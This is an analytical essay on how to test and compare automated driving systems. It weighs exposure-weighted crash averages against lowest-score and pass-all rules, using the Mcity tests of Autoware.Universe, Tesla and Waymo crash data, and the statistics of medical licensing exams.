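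The estimates were also rough. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under 2 hours to more than 20. Extending the same two curves to 99% success gives horizons of under a minute, but these depend more on the assumed shape of the curve than on test results. Even 99% would be a poor score for a driving system in easy traffic, so an authority would need to test the system directly at each level.

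The method also assumes that success falls steadily as difficulty rises. METR measures difficulty by the time a person needs, but a machine can fail a task that a person finishes quickly. Similarly, driving software may miss a queue that needs only gentle braking. A tester who reports only the hardest level at which a car reaches 95% could overlook this failure, unless the car must also reach 95% at every easier level.

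## One driving system tested under both rules

Liu and colleagues ran both kinds of test on a real driving system, Autoware.Universe, which is open-source software meant to drive a car without human supervision inside its operational design domain. Most of the testing took place in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track in Ann Arbor. The Behavioral Competency Test covers separate driving skills and requires the system to pass every one. The Driving Intelligence Test produces a single crash rate, an exposure-weighted average for ordinary traffic.

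The idea of testing these things separately predates the study. Mcity (2020) describes the "ABC Test", which it proposed in 2019. The test has separate parts for the most common risky situations, safe behaviour across a wide range of scenarios, and corner cases at the limits of the operational design domain.

### A pass-all test of 14 skills

The researchers picked 14 skills that a driver in an American city needs, such as following another car, turning left across oncoming traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. The types of crash these skills help prevent made up 63.3% of all reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021.

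For 12 of the skills, the researchers sorted situations into the same five bands as for cut-ins, from trivial to infeasible. The thresholds come mainly from recordings of human drivers, so they differ between skills. When the car can avoid a crash by braking, the high-risk band starts at a deceleration of 3.64 m/s² if another vehicle turns right in front of the car, and at 5.59 m/s² if the car is merging into a roundabout. Braking is not enough when an oncoming vehicle drifts into the car's lane, so for that skill they used the time available for changing lanes, which is between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds in high-risk cases. The two skills without bands are obeying traffic lights and dealing with a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane.

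Liu and colleagues want to know whether the car would collide in any feasible situation that calls for the skill, so they do not draw more cases from common situations than from rare ones. Nobody can test every such situation, so they assume that a car that handles one case will very probably handle similar ones. This assumption covers a smaller range of situations when the case is harder, so hard conditions need more cases. They set the number of cases so that a car that passes all of them has the skill with 95% confidence, provided the assumption about similar cases holds.

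The researchers ran each of the 783 cases three times. One collision fails a skill, and one failed skill fails the whole test, so a single collision in about 2,350 runs would have failed the system. Autoware.Universe had 511 collisions and passed six of the 14 skills.

| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78 of 99 (78.8%) | fail |
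| Responding to an oncoming vehicle in its lane | 51 | 109 of 153 (71.2%) | fail |
| Responding to a left-turning vehicle | 99 | 165 of 297 (55.6%) | fail |
| Responding to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 102 of 222 (45.9%) | fail |
| Turning right | 37 | 36 of 111 (32.4%) | fail |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 8 of 120 (6.7%) | fail |
| Responding to a right-turning vehicle | 72 | 6 of 216 (2.8%) | fail |
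| Unprotected left turn | 91 | 7 of 273 (2.6%) | fail |
| Responding to a cut-in | 36 | 0 of 108 | pass |
| Following another vehicle | 40 | 0 of 120 | pass |
| Responding to a vehicle drifting over from the next lane | 36 | 0 of 108 | pass |
| Responding to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0 of 150 | pass |
| Dealing with a stopped vehicle partly in the lane | 84 | 0 of 252 | pass |
| Obeying traffic lights | 40 | 0 of 119 | pass |

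The percentages are shares of runs, although the researchers label them as shares of cases. The share of failed cases can be higher, because one collision in three runs is enough to fail a case. For instance, the seven collisions in unprotected left turns came from five of the 91 cases, or 5.5%.

### Very different results with the same verdict

In an unprotected left turn, the driver has to cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Autoware.Universe made the turn without a collision in 266 of 273 runs. In all seven collisions, the other vehicle was at most 1.1 seconds away from a collision when the case began. The software started braking at once but not hard enough.

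Its failures with pedestrians away from a crosswalk were much more basic. The car was travelling at 5 metres per second (11 mph), and firm braking stops a car from that speed in about 4 metres. It still hit pedestrians who had stepped out as much as 23.7 metres ahead, because it braked late and gently. It gave way in only two of the 33 cases, both of which started with the pedestrian about 25 metres away. In five others it avoided a collision by passing before the pedestrian reached its path.

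Both skills get a "fail", and cutting the pedestrian collisions from 78 to one would not change the verdict. Liu and colleagues publish the collision rates, so a reader of the study can see the difference, but someone given only the verdicts could not.

A "pass" also covers a wide range of driving, because it only requires avoiding collisions. When a vehicle drifted over from the next lane, Autoware.Universe often left it very little room, and in 31 of 108 runs the two ended up partly side by side. In one case it passed a stopped vehicle with about 24 centimetres to spare. It overshot the stop line in all 98 of its stops at traffic lights, by up to 1.6 metres. But when it followed another vehicle at a steady speed, it stayed at least 5.5 seconds behind, more than twice the longest gap the researchers count as normal.

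To record such differences, the researchers grade each collision-free run on a five-step scale from "aggressive" to "ultra-conservative". They take several measurements, such as the smallest gap between the vehicles, and the most aggressive result determines the run's grade. This is another lowest-score rule, but they publish the share of runs with each grade.

Mcity's earlier licensing test could produce scores instead of pass-or-fail verdicts. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Behavioral Competence of an Automated Vehicle* describes the results from Autoware.ai, an older generation of the software, as promising. Those results can't be compared directly with the later ones because the software and the test cases were different, but a scored test can show that a system is promising when a pass-all test would only record a fail.

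### Scores by difficulty level

Liu and colleagues report collisions by risk band for two of the failed skills. To show performance profiles, the table gives the runs that ended safely instead of the collisions.

| Difficulty level | Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Left-turning vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 6 of 27 (22%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| Medium-risk | 3 of 27 (11%) | 27 of 78 (35%) |
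| High-risk | 12 of 45 (27%) | 48 of 123 (39%) |

In both profiles, the software scored lowest at the medium level. With pedestrians, it scored highest at the high-risk level. In all 12 safe runs at that level, the car passed the crossing point before the pedestrian reached it, so better braking does not explain the higher score. A tester who checked only the high-risk level and expected the easier ones to go better would have overestimated the software at the other two.

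The bands may also exaggerate how hard some cases were in practice. The researchers classed at least 43 of the 108 cut-in runs as high-risk, which should mean that the car has to brake at more than 4.41 m/s². They also calculated how much braking each run required once the car had begun to respond, and it was 2 m/s² or less in 104 of the 106 runs with a figure. They do not explain the difference, and until someone does, the pass on cut-ins is weaker evidence about hard cut-ins than the high-risk label suggests.

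### One crash rate from 3,500 laps

For the Driving Intelligence Test, the researchers ran the software on a fixed route through a simulation of Mcity, with main roads, traffic lights and roundabouts. Each lap ended when the car completed the route or crashed. They ran about 3,500 laps over around 936 hours.

The other vehicles behaved like human drivers and made similar mistakes. Every simulated driver had a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while, and the researchers adjusted these chances until the simulated crashes resembled those in police records. Simulated human traffic crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The researchers then made dangerous moves more frequent and corrected for this with importance sampling.

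Autoware.Universe crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 330 miles. Human drivers crash about once every 330,000 miles, so the software's rate was about 1,000 times theirs.

This result is compatible with a collision in more than a fifth of the competency runs, because the competency test leaves out trivial situations and concentrates on risky ones, while most of a lap is uneventful. An authority could use the lap result, but not the competency result, to estimate how many crashes a fleet would cause. However, developers can't use the lap result to identify which skill to work on. The researchers break the crashes down by type and by speed at impact, but not by difficulty level.

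### What each test missed

Liu and colleagues highlight three faults found during the laps. One occurred in a small roundabout, where another vehicle edging in at a particular position caused the software to replan its path, run into an error and get stuck. The developers fixed this error after the researchers reported it. Another occurred at a junction, where the car stopped during a left turn on a green light and blocked the traffic behind it. It was waiting for a vehicle facing a red light on the crossing road, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights. The developers' manual already listed this problem as a known limitation.

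None of the 14 skills in the competency test covers those two faults. The remaining fault is that the car doesn't slow down for aggressive drivers when it has priority, for example when someone forces their way into a roundabout. This weakness also showed up in the competency test, where one of the skills is responding to a vehicle merging into a roundabout, and 46% of those runs ended in a collision.

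The two faults that appeared only in the laps do not necessarily raise the crash rate, because a car that stops in the wrong place has not crashed. In the May 2025 version of the study, Liu and colleagues say they excluded laps in which the car got stuck. They found these faults by examining individual laps, so a reader who saw only the crash rate would not know about them.

The lap test appears to have missed the pedestrian problem. The researchers mention only vehicles in the background traffic, and the four types of crash they illustrate are all between vehicles. If the route had no pedestrians, the software's worst skill, avoiding them, did not affect its crash rate.

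The competency test found the pedestrian problem and narrowed it down. At a marked crosswalk, the same software at the same speed had no collisions in 150 runs. It started to brake within 1.5 seconds of the pedestrian stepping out, compared with up to 3.1 seconds elsewhere. The 2025 version attributes the failures to the software not recognising that people intend to cross when there is no crosswalk.

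### Six passes in 2025 and a different six in 2026

The May 2025 version, in which the researchers called the competency test the Driver Licensing Test, also reports six passes out of 14. (The introduction gives eight, but the abstract and the table of results both give six.) The system passed only four skills both times, and its results on several others changed a lot.

| Skill | Failed cases, May 2025 | Failed cases, October 2026 | Verdict |
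|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to a cut-in | 14 of 46 | 0 of 36 | fail, then pass |
| Responding to a vehicle drifting over from the next lane | 7 of 46 | 0 of 36 | fail, then pass |
| Unprotected left turn | 0 of 53 | 5 of 91 | pass, then fail |
| Merging into a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 4 of 40 | pass, then fail |
| Responding to a right-turning vehicle | 39 of 72 | 3 of 72 | fail both times |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle in its lane | 51 of 51 | 37 of 51 | fail both times |
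| Responding to a left-turning vehicle | 21 of 57 | 55 of 99 | fail both times |
| Responding to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 26 of 33 | 26 of 33 | fail both times |

The totals alone suggest that nothing changed. Four verdicts changed, but the verdict for the skill that improved most did not. Failures with right-turning vehicles fell from more than half of the cases to three in 72, and the system still failed that skill.

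In the 2026 papers, the researchers neither mention the earlier results nor explain the changes. One possible cause is the choice of cases. In 2025 they divided each risk band into a grid and tested the centre of every cell, whereas in 2026 they chose cases with the confidence method. The number of cases also changed for four skills. This could explain the different result for the unprotected left turn, because all five failed cases began with the other vehicle very close, and 53 cases could have missed that small set of conditions more easily than 91.

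The other results are harder to explain this way. The number of cases stayed at 40 for merging into a roundabout and at 72 for right-turning vehicles, although the cases themselves may have changed. A fall from 39 failures to three suggests that the software, its settings or the simulator changed as well, but the researchers report no such change.

The improvement with oncoming vehicles is smaller than it appears. The car did not steer out of the way in any of the 153 runs in 2026. Of the 44 runs without a collision, 24 ended before the vehicles met, and in the other 20 the oncoming vehicle passed without touching the car. Leaving out the 24 unfinished runs raises the collision rate from 71% to 84%.

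Both versions report the same lap results, including the crash rate, number of laps and hours of simulation, so the researchers seem to have repeated only the competency test. If the software changed between the tests, the two results published in 2026 come from different versions of it.

### Perfect information, simulated traffic and one weak system

The researchers bypassed the part of Autoware.Universe that interprets sensor data and gave the system the exact position of every road user. Its collisions therefore came from its predictions, decisions and control of the car. With real cameras and laser scanners, it would also make mistakes about what was around it, so it might fail some of the skills it passed. The tests also leave out conditions that make it hard to see, such as glare.

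They then ran the software in a Lincoln MKZ on the real Mcity track with virtual traffic, but again gave the software exact positions. It crashed in a variety of ways, as it had in the simulation. In one crash, the car was crossing on a green light and braked for a vehicle running a red light, but still hit it.

On the same track, the researchers tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving on its own sensors against a robotic platform carrying a dummy car or a dummy child. They tested two skills that Autoware.Universe had failed badly, responding to a left-turning vehicle and to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five for each skill. The researchers ran far fewer cases than the 99 and 33 in the simulated tests, and meant only to show that such tests are feasible on a real track.

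Autoware.Universe did so badly that it would fail under either rule, so the study does not test what an authority should do when the rules disagree. Testing that would require several systems close to the pass mark, some with better crash rates and others with better results on the separate skills.

The researchers also do not report how human drivers would do on the competency test's 783 cases, although they used human braking to set the bands and describe the test as covering situations in which people should perform reliably. On the lap test, the software is about 1,000 times worse than people. But nobody knows whether a careful human driver would have passed the unprotected left turns, where the software collided in 2.6% of runs.

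## When the tested mix of conditions differs from real use

Liu and colleagues' crash rate for Autoware.Universe applies to traffic like that in their simulation. On streets with more close cut-ins, the same software would crash at a different rate. Every exposure-weighted average has this limit, and the two sides first disagree here. Supporters of averaging think testers can find out how often a system will meet each difficulty level, while supporters of the lowest-score rule doubt that anyone knows this before launch or that it will stay the same afterwards.

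### The mix at which B overtakes A

Only easy and hard situations separate systems A and B. A's failure rate is 0.4 points lower than B's in easy situations and 7 points higher in hard ones. If medium situations stay at 9% of use and hard ones make up a share h, easy ones make up 0.91 − h. The two systems then fail equally often when

0.004 × (0.91 − h) = 0.07 × h

which gives h = 0.00364 / 0.074, or about 4.9%.

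| Hard situations | A's failures per 10,000 | B's failures per 10,000 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 57 | A |
| 3% | 48 | 62 | A |
| 4.9% | 67 | 67 | level |
| 10% | 117 | 80 | B |

An authority that estimates the hard share at 1% can be wrong by a factor of nearly five and still be right to prefer A. Severity changes this margin. If a failure at the hard level does k times the harm of any other failure, the break-even share becomes

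h = 0.00364 / (0.07k + 0.004)

With k = 3, as in the earlier injury example, the two systems do equal harm when hard situations make up 1.7% of use. If we estimate that share at 1% and it is really 2%, we will choose the more harmful system.

### Worse at every level, better on average

The calculation so far assumes both systems face the same mix of conditions. Published safety records often come from fleets that work in different places, and comparing their averages can then make the less safe system look safer. Suppose A runs in a busy city centre, while a fourth invented system, D, runs mostly on quiet suburban roads.

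| Level | A's score | A's situations | A's failures | D's score | D's situations | D's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.9% | 7,000 | 7 | 99.8% | 9,500 | 19 |
| Medium | 99.0% | 2,000 | 20 | 98.0% | 400 | 8 |
| Hard | 90.0% | 1,000 | 100 | 85.0% | 100 | 15 |
| All | | 10,000 | 127 | | 10,000 | 42 |

D is worse than A at every level, yet it has a third as many failures. This reversal, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox, disappears when both systems get the same weights. In A's city centre, D would fail 204 times per 10,000 situations, against 127 for A. On D's suburban roads, A would fail about 24 times per 10,000, against 42 for D.

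Such a record can arise without cheating, because drivers and operators tend to use a system where it works well. Its record then includes more of the easy situations, while the hard ones are counted in someone else's record.

### Tesla's crash rates and the kind of road

From 2018 to 2022, Tesla published quarterly figures for the distance its cars travelled between crashes. In the reports up to early 2021, cars using Autopilot went 1.46 to 2.35 times as far between crashes as manually driven Teslas with safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

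Comparing crash rates with and without Autopilot mixes freeway driving with other driving. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) used a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, in which 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of miles without Autopilot. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. In a larger study of American drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them.

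His adjustment for the first quarter of 2021 shows the method. Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If f is its freeway rate and the factor of 2.01 also holds for Autopilot, then

0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9

so f is 22.3, and the rate on other roads is 44.9. The drivers in the larger study did 28% of their miles on freeways. In that mix, Autopilot's rate would have been 38.6. The same steps change the rate for the other Teslas only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5, so Autopilot's advantage that quarter falls from 51% to 22%. Over all 11 quarters, the average advantage falls from 43% to 10%, and in two of the quarters Autopilot comes out worse.

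The result depends on the factor of 2.01, which covers severe and police-reportable crashes, whereas Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed. For airbag crashes alone, the larger study gives 29 per 100 million miles on freeways and 26 elsewhere, so no adjustment would be needed. But those rates come from only about nine crashes, and newer Tesla data suggest that the type of road matters a great deal.

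Goodall could not compare Tesla's crash rates with those of American driving in general, because Tesla's reports left it unclear how severe a crash had to be to count. He estimated that correcting for drivers' age raised the reported rates by about 11%, because few Tesla owners are in the youngest and oldest groups, which crash most. According to *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023), Tesla revised the figures in its past reports in January 2022 to fit new categories.

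Tesla's online dashboard *Article 39* gives the breakdown that the early reports lacked. It supports Tesla's request for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which, like Autopilot, needs a supervising driver. The figures cover airbag-type crashes in North America from January to October 2025, and Tesla checked the data with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW.

| Road | Share of manual miles | Manual crashes per million miles | Share of Full Self-Driving miles | Full Self-Driving crashes per million miles | Difference |
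|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 46% | 0.213 | 63% | 0.118 | −45% |
| Main through road | 10% | 0.459 | 11% | 0.144 | −69% |
| Busier town street | 33% | 0.760 | 22% | 0.383 | −50% |
| Local street | 11% | 0.999 | 4% | 0.597 | −40% |
| All, each with its own mix | | 0.507 | | 0.200 | −61% |
| All, both with the manual mix | | 0.507 | | 0.262 | −48% |

Using the same mix of roads for both sides of the comparison cuts Full Self-Driving's advantage from 61% to 48%. Full Self-Driving is ahead on every kind of road, so this is not a case of Simpson's paradox. However, Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, all of which may affect when drivers switch the system on.

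In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025) thinks drivers use FSD on easier miles, and mentions reports that it turns off in sun glare. He also objects to Tesla's comparison with the American average, which covers cars that are more than 12 years old on average. On highways, FSD went 5.9 times as far between major crashes as that average, but 1.8 times as far as modern Teslas without it. The FSD crash rates measure the software together with its supervising driver, not the software alone.

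### Comparing crashes with crashes

Few operators of driverless cars publish their mileage, so some researchers compare the crashes themselves. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched each of 548 California crashes involving automated vehicles with five human-driven crashes at the same place or nearby, controlling for the day of the week and the time of day. Compared with the human-driven crashes, the automated vehicles' crashes had 5.25 times the odds of happening at dawn or dusk, about twice the odds of happening while the vehicle was turning, and a third of the odds of happening in rain.

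The paper presents these results as differences in the chance of crashing, but its method can't establish that because it doesn't count trips without a crash. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers have 950 crashes in daylight and 50 at dusk, while an automated fleet has 190 and 25. The fleet is safer in both conditions, with 80% fewer crashes in daylight and 50% fewer at dusk. Yet the odds that one of its crashes happened at dusk are 2.5 times as high as for human drivers, because its safety advantage is smaller at dusk. Similarly, the low figure for rain could mean that the vehicles cope well with rain or that their operators kept them out of it.

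The dusk result also rests on few cases. In their supplement, Abdel-Aty and Ding report that 2.55% of the 548 crashes, or about 14, happened at dawn or dusk, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.6 to 10.8. In the full set of human-driven crashes, 4.9% happened at dawn or dusk, so the finding appears only after matching.

The closest evidence on turning comes from *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which compares federal reports of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was only 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on how serious a crash had to be to count. An AI model sorted the crash reports by type, and Jang could not directly check how well it recognised these crashes. However, the model would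 have had to miss more than half of them to explain the whole difference.

Jang doesn't present this as a refutation. The later analysis covers only driverless operation, with Waymo accounting for 79% of the crashes, and it separates turns across traffic from other turns. It also compares crashes only with other crashes, so it can't give a crash rate either.

### Waymo's results by type of crash

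Waymo publishes its mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, used 56.7 million of those miles, all driven with nobody behind the wheel. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 93% fewer that involved no other vehicle and 74% fewer side impacts.

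EVwire, a newsletter, reports that Waymo had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. On its website, Waymo breaks down crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, whoever was at fault. The benchmark is the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
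|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 241 | 12 | −95% |
| Front to rear | 57 | 34 | −41% |
| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 | −100% |
| Secondary crash | 30 | 19 | not significant |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 23 | 3 | −87% |
| Head-on | 13 | 9 | not significant |
| Other | 9 | 2 | −79% |
| All | 427 | 79 | −81% |

More than half of the benchmark crashes happen at intersections, where Waymo's advantage is large. Excluding intersection crashes, Waymo had 67 crashes against the benchmark's 186, or 64% fewer. The overall figure therefore depends on how many intersections the cars cross, and it would be a poor forecast for a service that ran mainly on freeways.

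Waymo's researchers deal with this by building separate benchmarks for each kind of place. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) used police reports and traffic volumes to calculate human crash rates for urban areas in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas. They separated freeways from surface streets, whereas earlier benchmarks covered only surface streets. These benchmarks use crashes and mileage from the areas concerned, while Goodall had to borrow a ratio from other drivers' cars.

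Adjusting for location leaves other differences, such as how often the car is empty. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the car. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, so empty seats account for about 42% of the gap. A regulator counting injuries can fairly include this benefit, since an empty car puts fewer people at risk, but a tester measuring how well the software drives has to remove it.

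The breakdown by crash type, like Waymo's figures for pedestrians and cyclists, doesn't show how hard the situations were. A front-to-rear crash may follow a gentle slowdown or a van swerving in two metres ahead.

### Why most crashes happen in ordinary conditions

Liu and colleagues infer from their figure of over 90% that testers shouldn't focus mainly on rare extreme cases. They cite Abdel-Aty and Ding for the figure, which appears to come from that paper's supplement. Of the 2,100 crashes in the supplement, 93.5% happened on roads without roadworks, obstructions or similar problems, and 94.4% involved no dangerous driver behaviour. At least about 88% of the crashes must therefore have had both features, but the published shares aren't enough to establish that over 90% did. Nearly half of the vehicles had only driver-assistance systems.

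Similarly, 98.6% of human-driven crashes happened on roads without unusual conditions, mainly because most driving takes place on such roads. Suppose 99% of miles are on ordinary roads, and a car is ten times as likely to crash per mile on unusual ones. It will have 10 crashes on unusual roads for every 99 on ordinary roads, so 91% of its crashes happen in ordinary conditions even though those conditions are far safer. In the same way, 18 of System A's 28 failures happen outside the hard level, even though it fails a hundred times as often in hard situations as in easy ones.

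Driving on an ordinary road can also be difficult. Abdel-Aty and Ding's category does not depend on how close the other vehicles were, so a cut-in at two metres on a clear road counts as normal road conditions.

Liu and colleagues are right that testers who look only at extreme cases will miss much of the harm. But someone deciding whether a car can cope with hard conditions needs its failure rate in those conditions, and the share of crashes that happen in them doesn't provide that.

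### Choosing test scenarios by frequency or by harm

A count of crashes also doesn't reflect how severe they are. Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations* that Euro NCAP picks scenarios for its automatic emergency braking tests mainly by how often they occur, and so leaves out rarer collisions that do more damage. The researchers, from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Stanford University, instead chose scenarios from accident records by combining frequency with severity.

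Choosing test scenarios by frequency can lead to different tests than choosing them by total harm. If slow rear-end collisions make up 40% of crashes and each does one unit of harm, they do 40 units per 100 crashes. If fast collisions with stationary cars make up 4% of crashes but do 15 units each, they do 60 units per 100 crashes. A tester with room for one scenario would pick the slow collisions by frequency and the fast ones by total harm.

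Di Lillo and colleagues tested cars approaching a stationary car at 55 to 125 km/h, while the Euro NCAP tests of the time used 10 to 80 km/h. They also ran this scenario at night and added tyres and pallets lying in the road. A prototype that relied on lidar, a laser scanner, beat the 12 production cars in most scenarios. Luminar, which makes lidar sensors, paid for the study but had no part in its design or analysis.

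Their tests start at 55 km/h, so they leave out the slow, frequent collisions with stationary cars that Euro NCAP covers. Measuring harm would justify testing at both low and high speeds.

Under either rule, leaving out a scenario has the same effect as giving it no weight. The average can't include failures that never occurred in testing, and a car's lowest score is only the lowest among the conditions tested.

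### Keeping the weights up to date

An average is a fair guide to harm if its weights reflect how often each difficulty level occurs where the system will run. Crashes per mile aren't enough, because a comparison also depends on the benchmark, geography, operating conditions and operational design domain, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out. An operator can measure the mix before launch by sending human-driven cars with sensors along the planned routes and counting the situations they meet at each level.

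When the system moves to another city, the authority can keep the system's scores and replace the old exposures with those of the new city. This works only if the situations within each difficulty level are alike in both places. If most hard situations in the first city are cut-ins and most in the second are pedestrians at night, the old score for the hard level may be wrong in the new city, and the system needs more tests there.

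Both the mix of conditions and the scores can change after release. In Tesla's data, the highway share of Full Self-Driving miles fell from 68% to 63% between 2024 and 2025. If the crash rate on each kind of road had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the overall rate by about 8%. Over the same period, the crash rate on busier town streets fell by 43%.

Operators can detect a change in the mix much sooner than a change in crashes. Suppose an authority approves A on the assumption that 1% of situations are hard. In 1,000 logged situations, A should meet about 10 hard ones, or about 49 if the share has risen to the break-even point. Its failures would rise only from about 3 to about 7, and a rise that small could easily be chance. An operator that logs difficulty as well as crashes can therefore see that A is no longer the better choice for a route before many people are hurt there.

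## How sample size and the choice of levels change the lowest score

Testers who use the lowest score do not have to estimate exposure, but they still decide how many runs to give each level, where to divide the levels, and which cases are too hard to include. Each decision can move the lowest score by several points even if the system does not change. Critics therefore say the lowest score depends as much on the test as on the system, while supporters think careful test design can solve the problem.

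### Why the lowest measured score is usually too low

Suppose a system handles 95% of situations safely at each of five difficulty levels, and a tester runs it 100 times at each level. By chance, it might score 98% at one level and 93% at another. On average, the lowest of the five measured scores is 92.4%, although the system's true rate is 95% at every level. With ten levels, the lowest score is 91.4% on average.

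This happens because the lowest measured score can't be higher than the measured score of the level that is truly worst, and that score is right on average. If S₁ to Sₙ are the measured scores and s₁ to sₙ the true ones, then

average of the smallest S ≤ smallest s

An exposure-weighted average of the same scores doesn't have this bias, because good and bad luck cancel out on average. More testing shrinks the bias in the lowest score but doesn't remove it. With 1,000 runs per level, the lowest score averages 94.2% for five levels and 93.9% for ten.

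The bias is largest when a system performs about equally well at every level. System A scores 90% at the hard level, so far below its other scores that this level nearly always comes out lowest, and A's measured lowest score averages about 90%, matching its true value. System C handles 97.1% of situations at every level, so its true lowest score is 0.1 percentage points above B's. But with 100 runs at each of the three levels, C's measured lowest score would average 95.7% and B's 96.8%. Here the bias favours B, which has fewer failures, but it would lower the score of a system with even results just as much if that system were the safer one.

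A floor, or minimum score required at every level, becomes harder to meet as levels are added. If a system's true score is 95% at each level and each level is tested with 100 runs, it has a 62% chance of meeting a 95% floor at one level. Its chance of meeting the floor at every level is 9% with five levels and less than 1% with ten. With five levels, the system needs a true score of about 98% at each to have more than a 90% chance of passing. A system therefore needs a true score above the published floor to pass reliably, by a margin that depends on the number of levels and runs.

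Levels with few runs have the most influence on the lowest score. Suppose a tester runs four levels 1,000 times each and the hard level only 20 times, and the system's true score is 95% on every level. The measured score on the hard level will be 90% or lower about a quarter of the time, while the other four will almost never score that low, so the hard level is the most likely to decide the verdict.

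### Tests with no failures allowed

The result of a pass-all test depends even more on the test's length. A system that fails 1% of runs at random has an 82% chance of passing all of 20 single-run cases, a 37% chance with 100 cases and a 5% chance with 300. The Michigan competency test has about 2,350 runs, so a system that failed one run in 1,000 at random would pass it about one time in ten.

Supporters of pass-all tests can answer that a long test is meant to be hard to pass, because passing it is strong evidence. A system with a 1% failure rate gets through 300 runs without a failure only 5% of the time. An authority that sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. At the same confidence level, 20 runs without a failure only rule out failure rates above 14%.

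A system that fails one run in 1,000 has a tenth of the failure rate set by the 1% standard, but it would still fail the 300-run test about a quarter of the time because that test allows no failures. Allowing up to two failures in 630 runs makes the verdict fairer but takes about twice as many runs. A system with a 1% failure rate still passes only 5% of the time, while the safer system passes 97% of the time.

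These calculations also assume that each run is a separate piece of evidence. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), a review of test methods, describes a test generator that produced 330 scenarios and 52 accidents. Only four of the accident scenarios were distinct. The other 48 repeated them with differences that did not affect how the car should drive.

### Evidence from licensing exams

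Examiners have studied this problem for longer than car testers, because many professional exams require candidates to pass every part. The parts test different skills rather than different difficulty levels, but the statistics are the same.

One example is a set of medical exams at Heidelberg University, where students must pass two written papers and a practical exam separately. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015) analysed the results of 147 students in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*. Each exam had a reliability above 0.75, where 1 would mean that differences in marks reflect only differences between students. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many students truly met the standard in all three subjects and how often the pass/fail decisions were correct. Their estimates per 10,000 students are as follows.

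| | Students who meet the standard | Students who do not |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 9,768 | 232 |
| Fail with one attempt at each exam | 340 | 192 |
| Fail with three attempts at each exam | 22 | 108 |

With one attempt, only 3.5% of competent students have the bad luck to fail, but competent students so outnumber the others that they make up nearly two-thirds of those who fail. A safety authority that tests mostly good systems should expect the same pattern.

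Möltner and colleagues measured how well the verdicts from two equivalent sets of exams would agree, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three-exam rule scored 0.47, which is poor, but the individual exams scored only 0.33 to 0.41. Agreement was low mainly because few students fail and most of those who deserve to are close to the pass mark, so a little luck is enough for them to pass. These results give only mixed support to the view, often found in the examination literature, that the least reliable part decides who passes under such a rule.

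Heidelberg lets students retake each exam twice. In a model that assumes nobody learns between attempts, this protects competent students but lets more than half of the others pass. The same would happen if a maker could submit unchanged software repeatedly. System A, with a true score of 90% at the hard level, has about a 6% chance of scoring at least 95% in 100 runs. With three attempts, the chance that it does so at least once is 16%.

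Most exam designers in Britain don't require a pass in every part. Doctors who trained abroad take a practical exam with about 16 short stations, and need both a minimum total score and a minimum number of stations passed. Homer (2023), in *Setting defensible minimum-stations-passed standards in OSCE-type assessments*, found that the number of stations passed was almost as reliable as the total score, with reliabilities of 0.73 and 0.76. Because the rule allows several failed stations, one unlucky result seldom changes whether a doctor passes.

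A rule that allowed no failures would be far harsher. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* describes an eight-station test taken by 13 trainee surgeons. Nine passed on the total score, and the same number passed when they also had to pass half of the stations, but only one passed all eight.

Until 2024, candidates in the British exam had to pass 10 of 16 stations, however hard that day's stations were. Examiners now calculate the minimum for each sitting. They plot the number of stations each candidate passed against the candidate's total score, fit a straight line, and read off how many stations someone exactly at the overall pass mark would typically pass. Rounded up, that number was nine in about half of the full-length exams and ten in nearly all the rest.

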